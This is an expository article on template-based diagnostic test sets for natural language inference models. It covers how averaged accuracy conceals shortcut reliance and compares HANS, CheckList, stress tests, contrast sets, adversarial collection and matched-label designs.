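# Template-based test sets for finding systematic failures in natural language inference models

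## Natural language inference and what an overall accuracy score leaves out

Natural language inference (NLI), often called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Assuming the premise is true, the label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, traces the task's use as a test of language understanding back to FraCas, a set of about 350 problems that linguists wrote by hand between 1993 and 1996. The collections now in common use are more than a thousand times that size.

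Template-based test sets are a more controlled kind of collection, in which designers generate many sentence pairs from a few fixed patterns with known correct labels, then count a model's errors on each pattern. Designers build them mainly because of a weakness in the score that researchers usually report, the share of all pairs in a large collection that the model labels correctly.

### The three labels

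Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies after a stick, or they may not. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

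The sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the people who wrote the data for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The third label depends on a convention, because the words alone don't establish that "the pets" are the two dogs. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe one sinking, and are neutral if they may describe two. Bowman and colleagues addressed this by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

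"Must be true" also has a looser meaning in NLI than in logic. In linguistics, one sentence entails another only if the second holds in every situation where the first does. Poliak quotes guidelines from an early NLI competition under which an inference counted as true if it was very probable, even if it was not certain.

### SNLI and MNLI

Two collections dominate work on this task. Bowman and colleagues released the older one, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers, hired online for small paid tasks, saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions to fit three given labels: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers then chose a label without knowing the intended one. At least three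 of the five labels, counting the writer's, agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure for the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). Its premises come from ten genres of English, including telephone conversations, fiction, travel guides and government documents. MNLI has 392,702 pairs for training, 20,000 for development and 20,000 for testing. Half of the test pairs come from the five genres in the training data ("matched") and half from the other five ("mismatched").

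Some of the labels are debatable. In one MNLI pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The official label is neutral, but one of the workers who checked the pair chose entailment. Across the corpus, individual workers' labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, so a model that scores in the high eighties agrees with the majority label about as often as an individual worker does.

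### How a model arrives at a label

There are two main kinds of NLI model. The first is the fine-tuned encoder, and BERT is the best-known example. Its developers first trained this neural network on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and tell whether two passages belonged together. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) describes how researchers adapt it to MNLI. They put a special marker in front of the input, and the network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for the marker and for every piece of text after it. The marker's vector reflects both premise and hypothesis. An added output layer turns that vector into three scores, one for each label, and the highest score determines the model's answer. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, training on labelled NLI pairs teaches the output layer from scratch but only adjusts the rest of the network.

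A prompted language model is a general text generator that receives the task as an instruction, usually with no further training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ended the instruction by asking for one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. For models they could run themselves, they used whichever of the three words the model gave the highest probability as its label.

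On MNLI, the best prompted models now do about as well as the encoders. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured 87.8% accuracy for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, compared with 88.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B, both without fine-tuning. GPT-4o reached 81.5%. Readers can't tell from these figures which pairs a model got wrong, or whether the errors have anything in common.

### Why an average hides failures

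Suppose every pair in a test set belongs to exactly one of K types, such as pairs with a negation or pairs with a passive verb. Write w for the share of the test set that a type makes up, and a for the model's accuracy on that type. Adding up the correct answers type by type and dividing by the size of the test set gives

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K

Failures on one type of item can therefore lower a model's score by no more than that type's share of the test set. If a type makes up 1% of the test set, a model that fails every item of that type loses only one percentage point. The score can also stay high because the test set leaves out a type altogether. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) separates these two problems for current language models, calling the first a gap in the model and the second a gap in the benchmark.

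The rule "if all the hypothesis's words are in the premise, answer entailment" gives the right label for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives entailment, which is now wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data that support this rule and 261 that contradict it.

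The rule applies to 2,419 pairs and is right for 89% of them, about as often as a good model is right on MNLI as a whole. The 261 exceptions are 0.066% of the 392,702 training pairs. On a test set with the same mix, a model that got every such pair wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy, or about 13 items out of 20,000.

The exceptions are even weaker evidence against the word-overlap rule than their number suggests. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could keep the word-overlap rule and add a crude rule for negation, which would leave 128 pairs, or about 0.03% of the data. One of the remaining pairs has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency." A model has to use word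 order to get it right. Because such pairs are so rare, failing on them barely lowers the accuracy score, and training on them does little to move the model beyond the word-overlap rule.

A loss of 0.07 points would in any case be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, a spread of 1.2 points. They then tested the models on pairs from HANS, a template test set, in which the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Anyone choosing among the models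 by MNLI score would have had almost no information about this difference.

An overall accuracy score gives little weight to rare kinds of pair, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict accuracy on more pairs of the same sort. But how often each kind of pair appears in MNLI depends on what crowd workers happened to write when asked for three sentences, and there is no particular reason to expect the same proportions in the text where people later use a model. The average also doesn't show what a model has learned. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, make this complaint about leaderboards in general. They argue that a single average on held-out data conceals a model's reliance on superficial cues because the test data contain the same cues.

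### Labels without the premise

Word overlap is a cue that involves both sentences, but two groups showed that much of SNLI and MNLI can be solved from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the words and two-word sequences of the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets, and on six of them it beat always giving the most common label. These systems, called hypothesis-only baselines, could not be doing inference in the intended sense because they had no premise to reason from.

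| Data | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

(The MNLI figures in the last column are for the development data.)

These patterns result from how the workers wrote. Workers who had to write a definitely false sentence quickly often used "nobody", "no" or "never", so negation words came to signal contradiction. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" or "outdoors". For neutral, they added a purpose or a detail, which also made the sentences longer. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call these regularities annotation artefacts and trace some of them to the example about the two dogs, whose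 model answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick.

They then used their classifier to split the test sets, labeling the items it got right "Easy" and the rest "Hard". A strong model of the time, the Densely Interactive Inference Network, scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. The Easy part is 67% of the items, so the weighted average is 0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7, or 86.6%, which matches the reported overall score of 86.5% within rounding error. The model was clearly using some information from the premise, since 72.7% is far above chance, but the overall score does not show the gap of more than twenty points between the two parts.

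Schlegel and colleagues point out that a high hypothesis-only score suggests there are cues in the data without identifying them, and that a score near chance does not prove the data free of cues. Deleting the Easy items does not solve the problem, because it can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no", which leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses.

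New ways of writing the data have had mixed results. For the dataset in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers had to write hypotheses that strong models misclassified, and hypothesis-only systems do poorly on it. Having language models write the hypotheses seems to make the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models essentially the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A BERT model given only the hypotheses they generated reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Such cues still matter for models tested in 2026. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns, all eight language models in their study kept more of their accuracy on new items written in MNLI's style than on items written without its usual cues.

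Separate Easy and Hard scores are better than a single number, but each still combines results on passives, negations, conditionals and everything else in the corpus. The designer of a template test set picks one kind of sentence pair, such as a swap of subject and object, and generates as many examples as the measurement needs, so the pattern's rarity in MNLI no longer matters. One answer changes the error rate by almost eight points in a set of 13 items, but by only a tenth of a point in a set of 1,000. The designer also fixes the correct label and the vocabulary in advance, and can therefore include both pairs on which a suspected rule gives the right answer and pairs on which it gives the wrong one. In terms of the formula, the test measures each type's accuracy before weighting. It doesn't supply the weights, because it doesn't measure how often the pattern occurs in ordinary text.

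## What a template test set is, and how it differs from other diagnostic sets

A template has six parts: a premise pattern, a hypothesis pattern, slots in those patterns, a word list for each slot, constraints on which words may go together, and a rule that gives the label. The following template produces subject-object swaps.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise pattern | The {A} {V} the {B}. |
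| Hypothesis pattern | The {B} {V} the {A}. |
| Slots | A, B and V |
| Word lists | A and B: doctor, lawyer, judge, actor, student. V: visited, thanked, paid, warned. |
| Constraint | A and B are different words. |
| Labelling rule | Always neutral |

Three of its items, with the premise first, are:

- The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor.
- The judge thanked the actor. / The actor thanked the judge.
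- The student warned the doctor. / The doctor warned the student.

The template has five choices for A, four remaining choices for B and four verbs, so it yields 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 distinct items. With 20 nouns and 15 verbs, it would yield 20 × 19 × 15 = 5,700. All the items from one template that share an intended label form a template class, the smallest unit for which designers report an error rate.

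The constraint keeps the labels correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) released CheckList, a tool for writing such tests. It fills the slots with every combination of the listed words, as *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) explains. Here that would give 100 items, including 20 like "The doctor visited the doctor", where the hypothesis repeats the premise and the right label is entailment. Even with the constraint, adding "met" to the verbs would add 20 mislabelled items, because if the doctor met the lawyer, the lawyer also met the doctor. Other constraints keep the sentences grammatical. CheckList can choose between "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but it can't make several parts of a sentence agree, which many languages other than English require.

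If a model answers entailment on all 80 items, no single noun or verb can be responsible, because the error persists as the words change. The items all share the swap, but they also share the past tense, the sentence length and the complete overlap of words, so any of these could contribute to the error. Separating their effects requires further classes that have only some of these features.

Researchers have built several other kinds of diagnostic set for NLI and related tasks. They differ mainly in where their items come from, which affects how precisely researchers can explain a wrong answer.

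### Suites that experts write by hand

The FraCaS problems are the diagnostic set most similar to templates. *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996) offered them as a test for both language systems and theories of meaning. Each problem illustrates a principle, such as when a speaker can leave out part of a true sentence without making it false. MacCartney later rewrote the original questions as hypotheses in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. In one problem, the premise is "No delegate finished the report on time" and the hypothesis is "No delegate finished the report." The answer is "don't know", since some delegates may have finished late. The next problem replaces "no" with "some", so the hypothesis follows from the premise.

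The linguists who wrote the problems also decided the answers and added a short reason for some of them, so a failure can be traced to a named principle. But the set is small. Of its 346 problems, 80 concern quantifiers such as "no" and "some", and only 8 concern verbs. The two problems about delegates also differ in more than the quantifier, because one mentions a report and the other a survey. With only one item of each sort, we can't check whether that difference matters. The answers are also unbalanced. About 52% are "yes" and 9% are "no", so a system that always answers "yes" gets about half of the problems right.

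For *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) made a diagnostic set by hand, with more natural sentences. They took suitable sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, and edited each one in two ways to make a pair. They labelled each pair in both directions, which gave 1,100 items. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" neither entails nor contradicts "I have never seen a hummingbird", so the label is neutral. The second sentence does entail the first, so the label in the opposite direction is entailment.

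The edits are small, so the two sentences share most of their words and structure. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hypothesis alone gives away the label, and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance. But the hummingbird pair has two tags, one for quantifiers and one for double negation, so a wrong answer could come from either. Wang and colleagues advise using the set to compare models, not to compare one model's scores across categories.

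### Edits of existing items

It takes less work to get many items by starting with a labelled collection and changing it. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first studied the errors of one model, the best on MNLI among those that turned each sentence into a single vector. In a sample of these errors, they attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation, and found no obvious cause for 26%. They then wrote programs to produce large test sets for six of the suspected causes.

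Three of the sets rely on the fact that joining a hypothesis by "and" to a statement that is always true doesn't change whether the premise entails it, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. Naik and colleagues could therefore add "and true is true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set and keep the old labels. For example, the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" is paired with the edited hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true."

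They tested six models that predate BERT. The last column of the table below gives *Adversarial NLI*'s results for a later RoBERTa model, which had more training data and was tuned on development data for the stress tests. For tests with matched and mismatched halves, the figures are for the matched half.

| Test | Edit | Six models of 2018 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | None | 63.5–74.2% | 91.0% |
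| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3% | 67.4% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4% | 62.2% |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | 48.0–63.7% | 88.4% |
| Spelling | One misspelled word in the hypothesis | 51.1–68.3% | 86.3% |
| Antonyms | One word replaced by its opposite | 6.3–36.4% | 85.9% |
| Numbers | A changed quantity, or an added "more than" or "less than" | 21.2–31.3% | 80.6% |

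RoBERTa loses about 24 points when the phrase follows the hypothesis, but less than 3 when the same phrase is repeated five times after the premise, so the oddness of the phrase can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that the model treats new words in the hypothesis as a sign that the premise doesn't support it. The older models' errors fit this. For all six, wrong "neutral" answers made up a larger share of the errors on the word-overlap test than on the unedited items. InferSent's share rose from 35% to 86%.

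The negation test shows that a test's name can be misleading. Naik and colleagues included "not" in the added phrase because they expected it to push models towards contradiction. Wrong "neutral" answers increased instead, while wrong "contradiction" answers did not, so the extra words were again the likely cause. With an edit like this, a designer can trace a failure to the whole added phrase but not to one word in it.

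Labels in these three sets come from the MNLI workers and include their mistakes. In the antonym and number sets, the program assigns labels by rule, which sometimes produces wrong ones. When three people checked 100 antonym items, at least two agreed with the label "contradiction" on 86 of them. The other 14 are too few to explain accuracies between 6% and 36%. Every item in the antonym set is labeled "contradiction", so a model could score 100% by always giving that answer.

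Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed making small edits to test items that usually change the right answer, whereas adding "and true is true" preserves it. An expert makes the edits without looking at any model's output. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. These don't include SNLI or MNLI, but one of them, PERSPECTRUM, has a similar form: the model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. For example, the statement "School uniforms emphasize the socio-economic divisions they are supposed to eliminate" opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. An expert changed "worn" to "banned", so the statement now supports the claim.

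Because each original item is grouped with its edited versions, Gardner and colleagues could also report consistency, the share of these sets in which a model gets every item right. A model that overlooks the difference between "worn" and "banned" would get half of the items right but no complete set right. RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the original PERSPECTRUM items and 85.7% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 78.8%. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, another model fell from 79.9 to 54.2 points, with a consistency of 39.0%. People scored about the same on the edited PERSPECTRUM items (90.3%) as on the originals (91.5%), so the edits had not simply made the task harder.

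A failure in a contrast set is easy to locate because only a few words have changed. It is harder to tell how general the failure is, because the next expert edit changes something else. Most edits took the experts one to three minutes each. Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could make these edits, because reliably changing the right answer for an arbitrary sentence nearly requires understanding it. Templates avoid this problem because the designer chooses both the sentence pattern and the edit in advance. The designer then has to work out the label only once for each pattern, provided the word lists contain no exceptions.

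### Items that people or language models find

The test sets described so far depend on a designer's idea of what might go wrong, but people can also search for failures by trying to fool a model. For *Adversarial NLI*, or ANLI, a worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and saw the model's probabilities for the three labels. The worker kept trying until the model got one wrong or the attempts ran out. Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke ties. Workers did this in three rounds, each against a stronger model or group of models.

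In one item from the second round, the passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment. The official label is contradiction, though one of the three checkers chose neutral. An expert tagged the item as involving conjunction, inference from what the passage leaves unsaid, and factual knowledge. Any of these, or the length of the passage, could explain the error. The method is good at finding failures, but it controls little besides the passage and the target label, so the causes of those failures are hard to identify.

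It also gives a distorted picture of how common failures are, because the test sets contain only items that the target model misclassified. This is the only reason BERT scored 0% on the first-round test. In the second round the target was a group of RoBERTa models, and RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the resulting test. BERT scored 32.6%, although it was weaker than RoBERTa on MNLI (86.3% against 90.9%) and neither model had been trained on the second-round data. The percentage of all the workers' hypotheses that the target misclassified, with the label confirmed, is more informative. It fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, but it also depends on how inventive the workers were.

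*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to search for failures and templates to measure them. It covered sentiment and toxic language, not NLI, but the procedure could be adapted. The researchers had Llama 2 write 100,000 sentences, labelled them with both Llama 2 and a smaller fine-tuned classifier, and kept the 10,000 on which the two disagreed most. People then read these sentences, looked for recurring phrases, guessed what was causing the disagreements and wrote a template for each guess.

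One of the templates is "I thought this {noun} was {negative adjective}. But I was wrong." The researchers labeled it positive. A RoBERTa classifier that was right on 92.4% of a standard test misclassified 3,731 of the 4,814 sentences from this template (77.5%). Before that step, the evidence consisted of disagreements between two models, either of which might have been wrong. The template let the researchers measure an error rate for a known construction with a known label.

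The search misses sentences on which Llama 2 and the classifier make the same mistake, because no human reads the sentences on which they agree. Zhao and colleagues also noticed frequent failures on irony and similes but couldn't find templates for them. Irony depends on the particular situation, which a fixed pattern with interchangeable nouns removes.

### Control and naturalness

The more of a sentence the designer fixes, the easier it is to tell what caused an error, but the less the sentence resembles what people write. FraCaS and simple templates are near the controlled end of this range, and ANLI is near the natural end. The GLUE set and contrast sets fall in between because experts make small changes to existing text. Testing on artificial sentences alone can't show whether a failure carries over to ordinary text.

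Unnatural sentences can still be easy to label. When Naik and colleagues showed people the items with "and true is true", the people's labels matched the official ones 91% of the time on the word-overlap test and 85% on the length test. This is similar to the agreement on ordinary MNLI items, which is a fair reply to the complaint that such items are too strange to label. It doesn't show that a model's failure on them matters in practice, because hardly anyone writes "and true is true".

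Automatic generation can also add cues to the label. Poliak describes a dataset whose non-entailed hypotheses replace one word with another that people had judged not to be a paraphrase. Some of these hypotheses are ungrammatical, such as "unemployment is at an all-time poor." A model can reject that sentence without comparing it with the premise, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can identify words with the same meaning. Templates carry the same risk whenever the sentences for one label are clumsier than those for another.

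### Testing one shortcut or covering many abilities

Template sets serve two purposes. Some test a specific suspicion about how a model arrives at its answers. The standard example is HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, which tests whether models rely on word overlap and two related shortcuts. Other sets cover a long list of abilities to find out where a model is weak. CheckList belongs to this second group. Its users write templates for each combination of language ability and test type. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) applies the method to NLI.

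A coverage set need not consist of templates. For *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) assembled existing datasets for 36 phenomena in eight categories, from word meaning to common sense, and evaluated models on each phenomenon separately. They also estimated how hard each dataset was for a model to learn, and the estimates varied widely. Conditionals were among the easiest, and monotonicity (roughly, when a more general or more specific word can replace another) was the hardest. A lower score on one phenomenon may therefore reflect harder items rather than a particular weakness of the model.

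The two purposes call for different designs. A designer testing for a shortcut can predict how a model that uses it would label every item, including which wrong label it would give. Answers that match these predictions, both where the shortcut is right and where it is wrong, are fairly specific evidence that the model relies on it. A coverage set usually comes with no such predictions, so a low score on passives shows only that something about those items is difficult, and further tests are needed to explain why.

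On either kind of set, a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues note that contrast sets can show that a model gives wrong answers but can't confirm that it would always give right ones, since no set contains every relevant item, and that other kinds of test have the same limit. A model that passes a word-overlap test may still use a different shortcut, and one that passes a coverage set may rely on a cue that happens to work throughout it.

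A test designed to measure an ability can also measure reliance on a shortcut. Naik and colleagues designed their number test to check whether models can reason about quantities, and none of the six models scored above chance. In the best and worst of these models, about 78% of the errors were wrong "entailment" answers. The premise and hypothesis in these items are nearly identical apart from a number or a phrase like "less than", so the word-overlap rule predicts the same errors. A model that can't handle numbers would fail these items, but a model that can handle them might also fail if it relies on word overlap.

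## Designing matched entailment, neutral and contradiction classes

Designers use matched classes to find out whether an error comes from a shortcut or some other weakness. These classes have different labels but share their words, length and structure, except for the feature that decides the label. A model that gives matched classes the same answers has missed that feature.

### One hypothesis, three premises

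The following family is a made-up illustration, not part of a published test set. Its hypothesis is always "The doctor reached the office."

| Premise | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor managed to reach the office. | Entailment | Managing to do something includes doing it. |
| The doctor hoped to reach the office. | Neutral | The hope may or may not have come true. |
| The doctor failed to reach the office. | Contradiction | Failing to do something means not doing it. |

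The three premises differ by only one word. Each has seven words and shares the same words with the hypothesis, so a rule based on length or word overlap gives all three items the same label and gets only one right.

A model that sees only the hypothesis also has an expected accuracy of one third, whatever it has learned, as long as every hypothesis appears equally often under each label. Consider three items that share a hypothesis, one for each label. The model's input is the same for all three, so it answers entailment, neutral and contradiction with the same probabilities p_E, p_N and p_C each time. The expected number of correct answers is p_E + p_N + p_C, which is 1 out of 3. This holds for any choice of people and places. On SNLI, hypothesis-only systems reach about twice that accuracy.

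### Crossing the verbs with negation

The family is still flawed because the verb alone predicts the label. A model could memorise that "managed" goes with entailment, "hoped" with neutral and "failed" with contradiction, and get every item right. This is a milder problem than word overlap, since the verb's meaning is a legitimate clue. But we couldn't tell from a perfect score whether the model combines the verb with the rest of the sentence or relies only on the label it memorised for that verb.

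Adding "did not" to the premises makes the difference visible. Linguists describe verbs by a signature, which records what the verb implies in a plain sentence and in a negated one. *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* (Ross and Pavlick, 2019) uses a list of verbs in which "manage to" implies that the event happened and "did not manage to" implies that it didn't. "Fail to" implies that the event didn't happen, and "did not fail to" implies that it did. "Hope to" implies neither, with or without negation. Three verbs, each with and without negation, give six template classes. The table shows the label that four simple rules would assign to each class (E for entailment, N for neutral and C for contradiction).

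| "The doctor …" | Correct label | Always entailment | "Not" means contradiction, otherwise entailment | Verb only | "Hope" means neutral, then "not" or "fail" means contradiction, otherwise entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| managed to reach the office | E | E ✓ | E ✓ | E ✓ | E ✓ |
| hoped to reach the office | N | E ✗ | E ✗ | N ✓ | N ✓ |
| failed to reach the office | C | E ✗ | E ✗ | C ✓ | C ✓ |
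| did not manage to reach the office | C | E ✗ | C ✓ | E ✗ | C ✓ |
| did not hope to reach the office | N | E ✗ | C ✗ | N ✓ | N ✓ |
| did not fail to reach the office | E | E ✓ | C ✗ | C ✗ | C ✗ |
| Classes right | | 2/6 | 2/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |

The verb-only rule scores 67%, twice what guessing would give, by getting every item right in four classes and every item wrong in the other two. From the overall score alone, a reader could conclude that the model understands these verbs fairly well and makes occasional mistakes. The last rule is even harder to detect, because only the "did not fail" items reveal it. The negated premises are two words longer than the plain ones, but each half of the table has one class for each label, so premise length does not predict the label.

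Even with crossing, items with "hope" are neutral in both forms, so a model can still label them from the verb alone. Fu and Frank (2023) point out the same weakness in *SETI*, their benchmark of inferences with similar verbs. In their items, "Someone hopes that…" never leads to entailment, so a model could learn to answer "non-entailment" whenever such a verb appears.

The remedy is to use verbs that are neutral in only one form. Ross and Pavlick list "attempt to", which leaves the outcome open in a plain sentence and rules it out in a negated one, and "refuse to", which does the reverse. With these two in place of "hope", no verb determines the label by itself, and the verb-only rule can get at most four of eight classes right. But four of the eight are now contradictions, so the labels are no longer balanced. The new neutral class is also questionable because, as Ross and Pavlick note,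 someone who hears "He did not refuse to speak" will usually conclude that he spoke.

Ross and Pavlick made a similar comparison with real sentences. They took 1,498 sentences from MNLI, made a negated copy of each, and asked people how likely the embedded statement was to be true. The table shows how often predictions from BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, matched those judgements for three groups of verbs.

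| Verbs | Plain premise | Negated premise |
|---|---|---|
| "manage to", "begin to" and others like them | 57% | 73% |
| "fail to", "forget to" | 80% | 52% |
| "hope to", "try to" and others that imply nothing | 21% | 44% |

A model that used only the verb would get almost every negated "fail to" and "forget to" sentence wrong. BERT got 13 of 25 right, though this is a small sample. It did worst on plain sentences with verbs like "hope to", where it predicted entailment with near certainty. People also leaned towards entailment, but less strongly. The groups use sentences on different subjects, so some of the differences between rows may not come from the verbs. The two columns are better matched, since every negated sentence has a plain version.

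### Explanations that predict different errors

A test can distinguish between two explanations of a model's behaviour only if they predict different answers for at least one class of items. This matters more than the number of classes.

*ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) is a good example. It starts from pairs in which the hypothesis replaces a noun in the premise with a more general or more specific one, such as "racehorse" for "horse". Falling off a horse doesn't entail falling off a racehorse, but *not* falling off a horse does entail not falling off a racehorse. A negation therefore reverses the direction of the inference if it applies to the relevant part of the sentence. *ScoNe* includes six versions of each of 1,202 pairs, which vary the number of negations and what they apply to.

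They also described two faulty rules. One ignores negation, and the other reverses the inference if there is exactly one negation, without checking what that negation applies to. The table compares these rules with DeBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI and two other NLI collections, and InstructGPT, an early prompted model that received worked examples and instructions to reason step by step.

| Premise | Ignore negation | Count negations | DeBERTa | InstructGPT |
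|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse… | 100% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse… | 100% | 0% | 86% | 97% |
| The cowboy, who was not very old, was not proud that he fell… | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 98% |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse… | 100% | 100% | 91% | 89% |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse… | 0% | 100% | 5% | 69% |
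| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not… | 0% | 0% | 5% | 43% |

Both rules get four of the six versions right, so overall accuracy can't distinguish them, but the second and fifth rows can. DeBERTa is right on 86% of the items in which a single negation is irrelevant and on 5% of those in which it matters, which is close to what ignoring negation would produce. She and her colleagues see the same flaw in InstructGPT, but its results match that pattern less closely. The set uses only entailment and neutral labels, so guessing gives about 50%, and a score of 43% looks more like guessing than a rule that is always wrong.

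These patterns are informative only for models that haven't been trained on the same kind of item. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that encoders fine-tuned on ScoNe's training data score above 99% on many of its parts, which leaves almost no errors to interpret. Tan and Blanco trained their encoders on SNLI instead.

### An early matched set of comparatives

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) built one of the early matched sets for NLI in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*. They wanted pairs whose label changes when only the word order changes, and comparisons made such pairs easy to write. They generated 14,670 pairs for each of three types, with a vocabulary close to SNLI's. In the examples below, the premise is always "The woman is more cheerful than the man."

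| Type | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The woman is more cheerful than the man. | The man is more cheerful than the woman. |
| More-less | The man is less cheerful than the woman. | The woman is less cheerful than the man. |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman. | The woman is not more cheerful than the man. |

The two models tested were both trained on SNLI. One was a bag-of-words model, which averages the vectors of a sentence's words and so has no information about their order. The other was InferSent, which reads the words in sequence.

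| Model | SNLI | Same | More-less | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.99% | 50.0% | 30.24% | 48.98% |
| InferSent | 84.84% | 50.37% | 50.35% | 45.24% |

The bag-of-words model must give both hypotheses in a row of the first table the same label because they contain the same words. It can be right on at most one of them, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Its accuracy is lower than that only if it sometimes predicts neutral, which is never correct here. If n is the share of neutral predictions, its accuracy is (1 − n)/2, so 30.24% on the more-less type means it predicted neutral about 40% of the time.

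On the more-less type, InferSent scores 20 points higher than the bag-of-words model, but barely above the 50% that a model can reach without using word order. The 20-point gain is therefore weak evidence that InferSent uses word order, although researchers often took any improvement over a bag-of-words model as such evidence.

InferSent's accuracy was similar on all three types of pair, but its answers differed greatly between them. It labelled most "same" pairs as entailment, most "more-less" pairs as contradiction, and "not" pairs more often as contradiction than anything else. A model that always answered entailment would also score 50% on each type, so the accuracies alone would not have ruled out that InferSent was doing this.

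Dasgupta and colleagues propose that the model relies on three rules: high word overlap suggests entailment, while a pair of opposites or an added negation suggests contradiction. All three work fairly well on SNLI. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the most overlap, only 8.5% are contradictions. Contradictions make up 61.2% of the pairs that contain opposites and 58.4% of those that contain a negation, compared with a third of all pairs.

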